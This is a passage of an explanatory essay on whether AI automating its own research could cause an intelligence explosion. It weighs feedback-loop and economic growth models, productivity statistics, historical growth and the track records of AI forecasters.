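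### Why the length of each round matters

The formula behind the opening table lets doubling times shrink forever. With a gap of 0.5, the sixteenth doubling takes one day, and all the later ones together take less than three days. No company could train and test a new model that quickly.

Ord compares the feedback to a microphone placed too close to a loudspeaker. The sound must travel back to the microphone before it can get louder again, so the volume rises in steps. At a distance of 30 metres, each step takes about a tenth of a second. A smooth curve approximates such short steps well enough, but a round of AI building its successor can last months.

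Suppose every round takes three months. By any given date, the AI has completed a finite number of rounds that each added a finite amount, so its capability can't reach infinity. It can still grow faster than any exponential. If each round squares an AI's score, a score of 10 becomes 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Each round contains more doublings than the last, so the doubling time falls towards zero even though the generation time stays at three months.

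Reaching infinity by a fixed date would take infinitely many rounds, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero quickly. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time takes 83 rounds to pass five years, but it still grows without limit. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. The gain per round then hardly matters, because even adding the same small amount each time would be enough to reach infinity.

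In 1985, before Christiano's similar account, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case, in which AI does all the work of making computers faster. But even if researchers could think of a faster chip in an hour, manufacturing it would still take time.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines may take decades, and designing a better way to pretrain models may take months. An AI can rewrite its scaffolding (the instructions and tools around the model) in seconds, but scaffolding is a small part of what makes a good researcher, and the gains from rewriting it would soon run out.

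He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Growth would start exponential at the speed of human research, then speed up as machines take over and rounds get shorter. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, and it would finally level off as AI nears some limit. The second phase could be very sharp even though it ends. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

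In the example with a gap of 0.5, suppose each round doubles efficiency and has a minimum generation time of one month. The first six doublings still take 18 months, because the minimum only applies from the seventh. The first ten take 22 months instead of 20, so the minimum has little effect at first. But the next ten take ten months instead of less than three weeks.

Davidson and Houlden also account for retraining time. They assume that a company uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs, so the pace of progress doubles about every six doublings of software instead of every five. This hardly changes their results. The adjustment works as long as training runs can keep getting shorter, so it addresses the worry about the first year of an explosion better than the worry about a lasting minimum training time.

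A company can also keep working during a delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures model to test what happens if companies wait before using each new AI model for research. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Six 60-day waits would add nearly a year if all research stopped during each one, but the delay is shorter because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

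### Why a rising growth rate can mislead

Ord shows that a growth rate can keep rising without growth ever reaching infinity, although in the simplest economic models a rising rate always leads to infinity by a fixed date. Suppose an AI's capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, and so on, with the monthly rate always rising by ten points. Capability would grow about 310-fold in the first year and would still be finite on every later date.

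The choice of scale can also make the same progress look steady or explosive. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Ratings are on a logarithmic scale, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. METR's time horizon could even go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening, if the AI no longer failed at the kinds of task in the test, however long they were.

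Real acceleration can also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts in which AI improves only some parts of model training, and these can look explosive for a year or more.

Suppose 90 percent of the cost of training a model comes from processes that AI can improve, and 10 percent from a process it can't. The efficiency of the first group doubles in six months, and each later doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before. Overall efficiency grows by about 10 percent a month at first and by almost 16 percent a month after a little over a year. Then the process AI can't improve starts to account for most of the remaining cost, and by the nineteenth month growth is below 9 percent a month, even though the other processes are improving faster than ever. Because AI can't reduce that last tenth of the original cost, overall efficiency can never rise more than tenfold.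 In practice, growth would probably slow sooner, because the improvable processes would stop accelerating once overall progress slowed.

Someone watching this company for the first year would see what looked like an intelligence explosion. They couldn't tell from data on overall progress how soon the spurt would end, but they might be able to tell from a breakdown by type of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making an existing model run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing a new architecture. A spurt is more likely to last if AI is also speeding up work on new architectures.

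## Trace the effect into the wider economy

AI research could speed up for years while the economy barely changes. If a company halves the cost of training its models, a hospital benefits only when the new models are cheaper to use or better at something it needs.

### Narrow and broad abilities

The simplest models of the feedback loop use a single number for AI's ability, so an AI that gets better at improving algorithms also gets better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise output. Only the narrow abilities are part of the loop, so an AI that keeps finding better algorithms can keep improving itself even if it never learns to run a warehouse.

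Whether AI's broad abilities also improve faster depends on how much each gain in algorithms adds to them. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twelve months, the second nine and the third just under seven. If these doublings make AI 20, 10 and 5 percent more useful to ordinary businesses, its usefulness grows by 1.5 percent a month during the first doubling but only 0.7 percent a month during the third, even though research is accelerating.

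Cunningham and colleagues think such a decline is plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, while good training data are scarce for much other work. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term. Discoveries so far fit this view, since mathematics and computer security have changed much more than drug development.

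The two kinds of ability overlap in practice. A narrow acceleration would probably include most work that a computer can check, and businesses pay a lot for some of that work, such as programming. Narrow progress could also become broad suddenly. For example, an AI searching for higher benchmark scores might find a way for models to learn from a few examples while they are in use. Such a model could learn an unfamiliar job without hundreds of experts writing training material for it.

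### How output pays for research

The economy also affects AI research. More capable AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips. More business activity also generates more data. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when an AI company spends its growing revenue on chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening.

In one such loop, better AI earns more money, which buys more computing power for training, and larger training runs produce better AI even without new algorithms.

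Several loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration can sustain one together, because their strengths add. The total must reach one. The loop through algorithms had an estimated strength of about 0.6, on generous assumptions. Suppose doubling a company's training computing raises its revenue by 15 percent, an elasticity of 0.2. The loop through training then adds 0.2. If the returns to research are one and chips make up two thirds of research effort, the loop through research chips adds another 0.13, for a total of 0.93. If revenue rises by 23 percent instead, the total is 1.1 and the acceleration sustains itself.

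Those revenue figures are invented, because nobody has good ones. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence of how much national output rises when AI improves. The figure for a single company is also hard to estimate, because AI companies get most of their budgets from investors, who pay for what they expect AI to earn. Spending on chips can therefore rise years before output does. It can also collapse while AI is still improving if investors change their minds.

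Economic loops are slower than the software loop because companies have to wait for chips, electricity and permits. In the United States, local opposition ended at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### A network of industries

Advances in one industry also help researchers in others. Better chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model of these links. In the model, ideas get harder to find in every sector, but research and automation in each sector make research in the others more productive.

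The model's condition for explosive growth uses a matrix, a grid of numbers measuring how strongly each technology affects progress in the others. Here is an invented example with two industries.

| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly advances in software | +0.6% | +0.5% |
| Yearly advances in chips | +0.5% | +0.6% |

If both technologies improve by 1 percent, each industry's yearly advances grow by 1.1 percent. The advances grow faster than the technologies they add to, so the growth rate rises. Neither industry could sustain this acceleration alone, because 0.6 is below one. The 1.1 is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops. Growth accelerates by itself whenever this eigenvalue is above one.

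Gains can build on themselves only if they come back to the industry they started in, so influence in only one direction doesn't help. If better chips did nothing for software research, the top right entry would be zero and the eigenvalue would fall to 0.6, however much software helped chip designers.

Money also connects the industries. An advance in farming raises output, and some of that output can pay for chip research, even though the advance itself may be of no use to a chip designer. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

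Davidson and colleagues then ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and other sectors only 5 percent automated, simulated growth became infinite within six years.

The 5 percent figure makes an explosion look easier to reach than it is, because the simulation also assumes that software research is fully automated, and people still do part of that work even at Anthropic. Weak links don't overturn the result as long as machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. But Jones and Tonetti found a much slower acceleration when they used the pace of past automation in US business.

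### When growth rises once, settles higher or explodes

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) compare many models of this kind. They distinguish automating research from automating the production of goods and services.

Suppose machines do all the research while people are still essential to production. Growth then explodes only if the returns to research, λ/β, exceed one, and one estimate for the whole economy puts them at about a third. At that value, automation would bring a burst of progress that fades, though the burst could be large. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and that capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

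After the burst, growth in technology would depend on population again, because people would still have to build the chips. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, the long-run growth rate rises from 0.33 percent to 0.5 percent. If the population stays constant, growth eventually fades, and the economy gains only a one-time rise in its level of technology.

Estimates of the returns to research that are based on human researchers may be too low for machines. As research has expanded, companies and universities have had to hire less able people, whereas a company can run as many copies of its best AI as its chips allow. A study that Trammell and Korinek cite corrects for this decline in ability and puts the returns to research at three fifths, which is still below one. Returns may be higher for research on software and chips than for research in general.

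Automating research could also do less for growth than this. If experiments have to follow one another, growth may reach a maximum rate that extra researchers can't raise. Competition could hold growth back too. A company invests in an invention because it expects to profit until a rival produces a better one. If AI cuts that time from ten years to one, the company may decide the invention isn't worth funding. In one model, partly automating research lowers growth for this reason.

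Automating production has a more reliable effect. When machines can easily replace workers, the supply of workers no longer limits growth, even if technology improves no faster than before. Suppose a robot produces enough in a year to pay for half of another robot, and its owners reinvest half of what it produces. The number of robots then grows by 25 percent a year, ignoring wear and tear. If each robot also gets more productive over time, the growth rate keeps rising.

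Because of land and other natural resources, growth could instead settle at a faster steady rate. Their share of income is below 5 percent. If it were 5 percent and stayed there, the economy would grow at 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with 1.5 times when machines earn a third of income. With technology improving by 1 percent a year, growth would rise from 1.5 percent a year to 20 percent. If resources were harder to replace than this assumes, growth would eventually slow.

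When both kinds of work are automated, nearly every case in the review ends in an explosion. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), another review of the arguments, gives the basic reason: in standard models of research-driven growth, doubling the workers and the equipment doubles output, and better ideas raise it further. Unlike human workers, the machines that replace them can be bought with last year's output.

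Trammell and Korinek also have a formula for the cases in between, where machines do part of the research and part of the production. Growth explodes if

ξ/(1−α) > β

where ξ is the percentage by which the flow of ideas rises with one percent more machines, and α is the same figure for output. Under competition, α also equals the share of income that machines earn, now about a third. If machines do all the research, ξ equals λ, and if they do half, it is roughly half of λ. The table shows how large α then has to be.

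| Returns to research (λ/β) | α needed if machines do all research | α needed if they do half |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 67% | 83% |
| 3/5 | 40% | 70% |

At the higher estimate, if research were fully automated, automating only a little more of production would start an explosion. But the formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between machines and workers. Most evidence suggests the elasticity is lower, in which case the work people still do would hold output back more than the table implies.

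### The case for gradual change

The economist Daron Acemoglu made perhaps the best-known low forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI will change by the average cost saving per task. AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, and he expected businesses to find it profitable in 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. An average cost saving of 14.4 percent on those tasks would raise productivity by 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percent a year. He thought even this was probably too high, because early studies had measured AI's savings on tasks that are easy to learn.

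Businesses also report modest productivity gains from AI. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of firms used AI, about nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity at their firm over the previous three years. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of the same survey, puts the average gain at 0.29 percent.

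People don't use AI enough for it to do much more than that. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and American employees for 1.8 hours. Even if AI doubled what an employee produced in those 1.8 hours, the employee would produce only 4.5 percent more in a 40-hour week.

Companies find it easier to buy AI software than to reorganize around it. Peck (2026) reports in *AI's anti-change agents* that, according to executives, most companies have given workers access to AI tools but haven't worked out what to do next. Joël Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, told Global News in *AI is not adding to Canada’s GDP* that businesses first fit a new technology into their existing routine, which helps only slightly. For example, electronic computers at first just took over the arithmetic that offices had employed people to do all day. The larger gains come from redesigning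 the business. Barnes & Noble used the internet to track its stock, while Amazon used it to change how people buy books. Redesign takes years because companies have to retrain staff and rebuild their processes.

National data also support the gradualists. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board found that AI has had only small effects on productivity and employment so far. They think the recent rise in US productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. An economist quoted by Moore (2026), in *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*, says many firms outside the technology industry have seen no financial return from AI.

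### Why the small effects may not last

Acemoglu's inputs describe AI as it was when he wrote, and today's models can do far more. If businesses used AI for 40 percent of tasks and saved 30 percent on each, productivity would rise by 12 percent over a decade, or a little over 1 percent a year. That would be a large gain, but far from an explosion. His method can't produce an explosion with any inputs, because it only adds up savings on existing tasks.

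Trammell and Korinek point out that Acemoglu and many others have modelled AI's effect on production but left out its effect on research. If AI raised the rate of technological improvement from 1 percent a year to 2 percent, output after ten years would be about 10 percent higher than otherwise, some fifteen times Acemoglu's estimate. His estimate could therefore be far too low, but this example is hypothetical, and research has not clearly sped up outside a few fields where answers are easy to check.

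The executives answered their survey between November 2025 and January 2026, before the models behind most of that year's discoveries existed, and they were describing the previous three years. For the next three, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent on average. Those in the United States expected 2.3 percent, while American employees expected only 0.9 percent. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which reports a separate survey of nearly 750 executives, found large differences between firms that these averages don't show. Average productivity can rise even if most managers never learn to use AI, because firms that use it well can take customers from those that don't.

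In a Financial Times survey of 94 economists, reported in udn's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業*, 54 percent thought AI would significantly raise growth and productivity in many or nearly all G20 countries within ten years. They are more optimistic than Acemoglu, but a significant rise could still mean only a percentage point or so, which is compatible with gradual change.

The hardest objection for gradualists to answer comes from Trammell and Korinek, who note that an explosion starting in AI research would give little warning in ordinary economic statistics. Flat figures therefore can't settle whether an explosion is coming, because they would look the same if AI never amounted to much. Evidence about the strength of the feedback loops has to come from inside the AI companies, at least at first.

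### Which statistics would move first

Spending on AI is already affecting the wider economy. Carollo and colleagues report that US investment in data centres has risen sharply, memory chip prices have increased, and AI developers account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. These figures reflect how much companies expect from AI, and would look the same even if AI later fell short of those expectations. How much the spending adds to a country's output also depends on where the equipment is made. Canadian purchases of computer equipment rose 28 percent in the first half of 2026, but three quarters of the equipment was imported, so it added little to Canada's output.

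If machines began to build more machines with little human help, the earliest sign should be a surge in the output of factories that make robots and computer equipment. Production of these goods could multiply while restaurants and hospitals still depended on people. Trammell and Korinek report little evidence of this in supply chains up to 2025.

Labour's share of income should also fall, towards zero in the most extreme cases. It has been falling in the United States. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it was 53.0 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. This fits widespread automation, but the remaining 47 percent includes profits and rents as well as the return on machines. Trammell and Korinek also thought other forces could easily explain earlier changes in labour's share.

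Productivity figures are closer to what the forecasts are about, but they vary a lot from quarter to quarter. The 3.6 percent in the Tribune's headline is the growth in a single quarter, expressed as an annual rate. Over the whole year, productivity rose by 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is slightly below the average of 2.2 percent since late 2019, so there is no sign of an acceleration. The Bureau had also just revised the previous quarter's figure from 1.4 percent to 2.1 percent, so even the direction of a small change can be uncertain for months.

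Part of AI's benefit won't appear in these figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted far more money to give up chatbots than AI companies earn from them. Someone who gets good free advice from a chatbot instead of paying an accountant is better off, but measured output may fall.

Figures for total factor productivity, which separate the effect of better methods from that of extra equipment and labour, are published late. The Bureau published its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* for 2025 in November 2026. If AI started to raise productivity growth from 2 percent to 3 in January 2027, the industry figures for that year would arrive in late 2028, and one year of faster growth would be weak evidence. By then, about a third of the time before growth became infinite in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues would have passed.

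## Check the forecast against history and past predictions

Machines have never taken over research before, so nobody can test models of a takeover directly. But the world economy has sped up in the past, and some predictions about AI are starting to reach their target dates.

### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer tried to explain why the human population grew faster as it got larger. He assumed that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. He also assumed, as Thomas Malthus had, that better technology fed more people instead of making them richer. Under these assumptions, a population twice as large should grow twice as fast.

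Population estimates going back a million years roughly fit Kremer's rule until the 1960s. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, so under the rule it should have taken 69 years to double from 3.2 billion, but it took 40.

Kremer also compared places that had lost contact with one another. About 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa. If ideas come from people, the largest land masses should have advanced furthest, because they had room for the most inventors. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa supported nearly five people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. This ranking fits the prediction, though large land masses also had more plants and animals to domesticate, which would have helped them even if the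 number of inventors made no difference.

The rule stopped working when richer parents began to have fewer children. Population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half. Technology kept improving, but it no longer produced more inventors. Machine researchers could restore that link, because a company can spend extra revenue on chips.

### Sudden jumps or one long curve

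In Kremer's account, growth rises smoothly with population. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) instead describes history as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they farmed. He estimated a doubling time of 6.3 years for industry, a pace the world economy has not yet reached because older ways of producing things still slow it down.

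The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as it had under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as it had under farming. If another change raised growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days.

Hanson later noted that each changeover took less time than the economy had needed to double in the previous period. By that measure, the changeover to industry could have taken up to nine centuries. The world economy now doubles about every twenty years, so the next changeover could take most of two decades and still fit the pattern.

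In Hanson's best fit, the shift to industry was smoother than the shift to farming because industry complemented farming, whereas farming replaced hunting. Factory workers still needed food, so slow progress on farms limited the whole economy. A shift to machine research would be smoother for the same reason if research still needed people for some tasks.

David Roodman fitted a single curve to much the same history. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he made the growth rate depend on the size of the economy, with random shocks along the way:

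growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how much faster a larger economy grows. If B is one half, the growth rate doubles whenever output quadruples. Roodman used estimates of output since 10,000 BC, and his best fit gave even odds that output would become infinite by 2047. He didn't believe output would actually become infinite, but he concluded that history gives little reason to expect steady growth to last, and that growth could also collapse if it used up natural resources.

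### Guesswork in the early data

Neither pattern is well established, partly because nobody counted people or output for most of the period. Estimates of the world's population in 10,000 BC range from about 1 million to 10 million. If it reached 200 million by the time of Christ, the low estimate implies that it doubled every 1,300 years on average, and the high one every 2,300 years. Estimates of early output are even less reliable, because economists mostly get them by multiplying population estimates by an assumed income near subsistence.

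Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the data before 1500 are too unreliable to show a steady acceleration over thousands of years. An Industrial Revolution with its own separate causes would explain the reliable data about as well. Hanson's version includes only two changeovers, which are too few to establish whether there will be a third or how large it would be.

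Roodman's curve fits the most reliable data poorly. The US economy is more than thirty times as large as it was in 1900. If B were one half, it should now be growing over five times as fast, but income per person has grown steadily at about 2 percent throughout. World growth also slowed after the early 1970s. This is a good reason to ignore the date of 2047. It is weaker evidence against an acceleration driven by machines, because growth levelled off in the same period that better technology stopped producing more inventors.

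### The forty-year delay in electrification

Even a major technology can take decades to affect productivity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, as the economic historian Paul David reported in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric motors supplied about half by 1920, and factory productivity surged over the next decade.

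Factory owners first used electricity to replace the steam engine, while keeping the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in single-storey buildings that were cheaper to build. But few owners would knock down a working factory to do this, so many waited for the old one to wear out.

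Electrification is a good guide to how long hospitals and banks may need to reorganise around AI, but a poor guide to AI research, where companies have little to rebuild. In June 2026 AI agents at OpenAI still did less work than its human researchers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). By October the agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work for each day a researcher worked, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Innovation could therefore change sharply inside AI companies while the rest of the economy takes as long to reorganise as it did with electric motors.

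### The pilot survey of 2025

Forecasters can use evidence that isn't in the historical record, such as the latest test results. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters" about a threefold acceleration. Superforecasters have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

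The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute, which counts both computing power and better software, would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median superforecaster gave an 8 percent chance. Both groups thought that improvements made after pretraining were the most likely to speed up, and that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to.

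They then said how particular findings would change their forecasts. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18 percent, while the experts' would barely move, to 20.5 percent. If AI beat people at day-long research tasks, neither group's forecast would change much, because many already expected that by 2027. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would still doubt it.

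The larger disagreement was about what an acceleration would do. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a year in which world energy use doubled or halved. The experts' median forecast was above 18 percent for each event, and the superforecasters' was below half a percent. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, whereas superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hold back its effects.

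With eight experts, one person's answer can shift the median, and on some questions participants' answers differed by a factor of a thousand or more. METR called the results only suggestive.

METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That makes 8 percent look low, but the finding covers one company and uses a different measure and starting period. If progress in 2026 ran at twice the old speed, it would have to run at four times that speed in 2027 for those two years to qualify.

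### Clark's 60 percent

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) made a forecast about full automation rather than speed. He gave at least a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He didn't expect this in 2026, but thought a demonstration with a smaller model could come within a year or two.

He relied mostly on public tests. In one, an AI had to reproduce the results of a published paper from its code. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. In another, AI systems had to improve small language models through further training. Their versions scored 25 to 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for human researchers' versions.

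Clark recognises that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but his main argument is that it may not need to, because AI research rarely depends on them. He says researchers mostly take a system that works, make it larger, find out what breaks and fix it. This is plausible for much of the work, but the remaining work may matter more than the time it takes suggests. In OpenAI's account of its research, staff said that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one pretraining specialist credited an AI agent with important ideas.

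Clark expects an uncreative AI to improve itself more slowly than one with new ideas, so his forecast could come true without a sharp acceleration. A threefold acceleration could also happen while people still supplied the ideas.

### What larger surveys can add

Larger surveys reduce the influence of any one person, but the answers still depend heavily on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. For the automation of every occupation, the even-odds date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been much closer.

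*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) repeatedly surveys a panel of experts, which makes changes in their views easier to see. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics. About a year after the panel's results came out, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list. The timing suggests that the panel underestimated AI in mathematics, although an event with a 60 percent chance by 2040 can happen early.

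Economists' growth forecasts are harder to check. The Financial Times survey asked economists about the next ten years, so their answers can't be judged until the mid-2030s, and even then people could disagree about what counts as a significant rise in growth.

### Who expected less than METR found

Most forecasters with predictions on record expected a smaller speed-up in 2026 than METR found. METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, thezvi reports, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had put the chance of such an acceleration at about 4 percent, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*.

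Greenblatt's prediction may have been less wrong than it looks. If AI caused half of Anthropic's acceleration, instead of the 80 percent that METR guessed, then AI made progress 1.3 times as fast, which is the top of his range.

Some people also underestimated what AI could do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* looks back at a forecast from early 2026, when the best model METR had measured could complete, half the time, software tasks that take people about five hours. The older trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. The author guessed 24 to allow for faster progress, but changed that view within about a month. By May, Clark cited a 12-hour result and reported that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought 100 hours by December was not unreasonable.

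For some kinds of work, even 100 hours may be too low. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated that by March the best public models, given enough computing, had a time horizon of a month to several years on easily checked software tasks. The horizon for a 90% success rate was much shorter.

### Who expected more

The best-known forecast of rapid progress is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the forecast, calculates that if METR is right, AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario.

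Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, checks the scenario on another measure, the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. In OpenAI's records of real research, that length grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario had implied. Naam and Lifland could both be right, since AI that needs frequent help can still make its users much faster. But the scenario expects AI to later work alone, and Naam's data are a serious problem for that prediction.

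*AI 2027*'s lead author, Kokotajlo, has a longer forecasting record than most. In 2021 he predicted events up to 2026 in a post that Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, considers remarkably accurate. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in 2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that did not arrive. Alexander worked on *AI 2027* as a volunteer, so his praise isn't independent.

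AI companies have made dated predictions too. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its target of having an automated research "intern" that month, meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI both set the target and judged the result, and allowing human direction made the target easier to meet. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed only 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, up from 13 percent in March. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

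Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", by which its chief executive meant AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction, restated it in a form that people could check, and concluded that it was unlikely to come true. It still looks unlikely, because in October AI at Anthropic was mostly helping researchers and not yet working alone.

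### How the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has published more revisions than any other group, so its forecasts are the easiest to check. The table draws on its *Timelines Forecast* (2025), *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and on Lifland's comments in November. The milestones vary, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| When published | Milestone | Median forecast |
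|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder (Lifland, from time horizons) | 2027, with an 80 percent range from 2025 to 2039 |
| May 2025 | The same, after a revision | 2029, with a range from 2026 to 2052 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | 3 to 5 years later than the April model |
| Early 2026 | AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers (Kokotajlo) | Mid-2028, down from late 2029 |
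| November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research (Lifland) | 2027, down from about 2030 |

The forecast moved to later dates in December 2025 mostly because of changes to the model, and back to earlier ones in November 2026 mostly because of METR's report. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took the first move as confirmation that AGI was not coming in 2027, and wrote that Kokotajlo no longer expected it this decade. A year later, Kokotajlo expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Marcus could still be right that AGI will not arrive in 2027, since the year has not begun.

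Yet every median in the table lies inside Lifland's original 80 percent range. Given the ranges, readers should have expected the dates to move by several years as evidence came in, even though the medians alone make it look as if the group completely changed its mind twice.

Christiano's change of view is larger. In 2018 he expected AI to visibly transform the economy well before it became general. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that he now sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very many people, or of someone or something overthrowing the government. The article describes this view as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. If his current view is right, his earlier forecast was wrong, because the economic statistics show no such transformation.

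### OpenAI's smaller increase

The November 2026 revisions depend heavily on what METR found at one company, and OpenAI's figures look quite different. OpenAI's frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the capabilities index. Epoch AI estimates that the field has improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17 percent higher, which is within the range Greenblatt expected for AI's effect.

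The two comparisons use different baselines. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, the first of which came out in September 2024. The 14 points therefore already include much of that acceleration. METR's starting period for Anthropic begins six months before the first reasoning model and ends in October 2025, so it includes some of the slower progress that came before those models.

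OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the agents make those who remain about 1.7 times as productive (1 divided by 0.6). That is far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. OpenAI's question is better because it makes people compare AI with something whose value they know.

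Speed-ups of 2x at Anthropic and 1.2x at OpenAI could both be accurate, since Anthropic may use AI better or may have started from a slower pace. But a forecaster who moved a date by three years after METR's report should move it partway back after OpenAI's.

### How much one result should count

Suppose one forecaster gave a doubling of speed a 4 percent chance and another gave it 40 percent. If the doubling certainly happened, the result favours the second forecaster by ten to one. But if investigators would also find a doubling one time in five when none had occurred, the first forecaster should have put the chance of that finding at 23 percent and the second at 52 percent, so it favours the second by only a little over two to one. Most of METR's evidence is redacted, so outsiders can't tell which calculation is closer.

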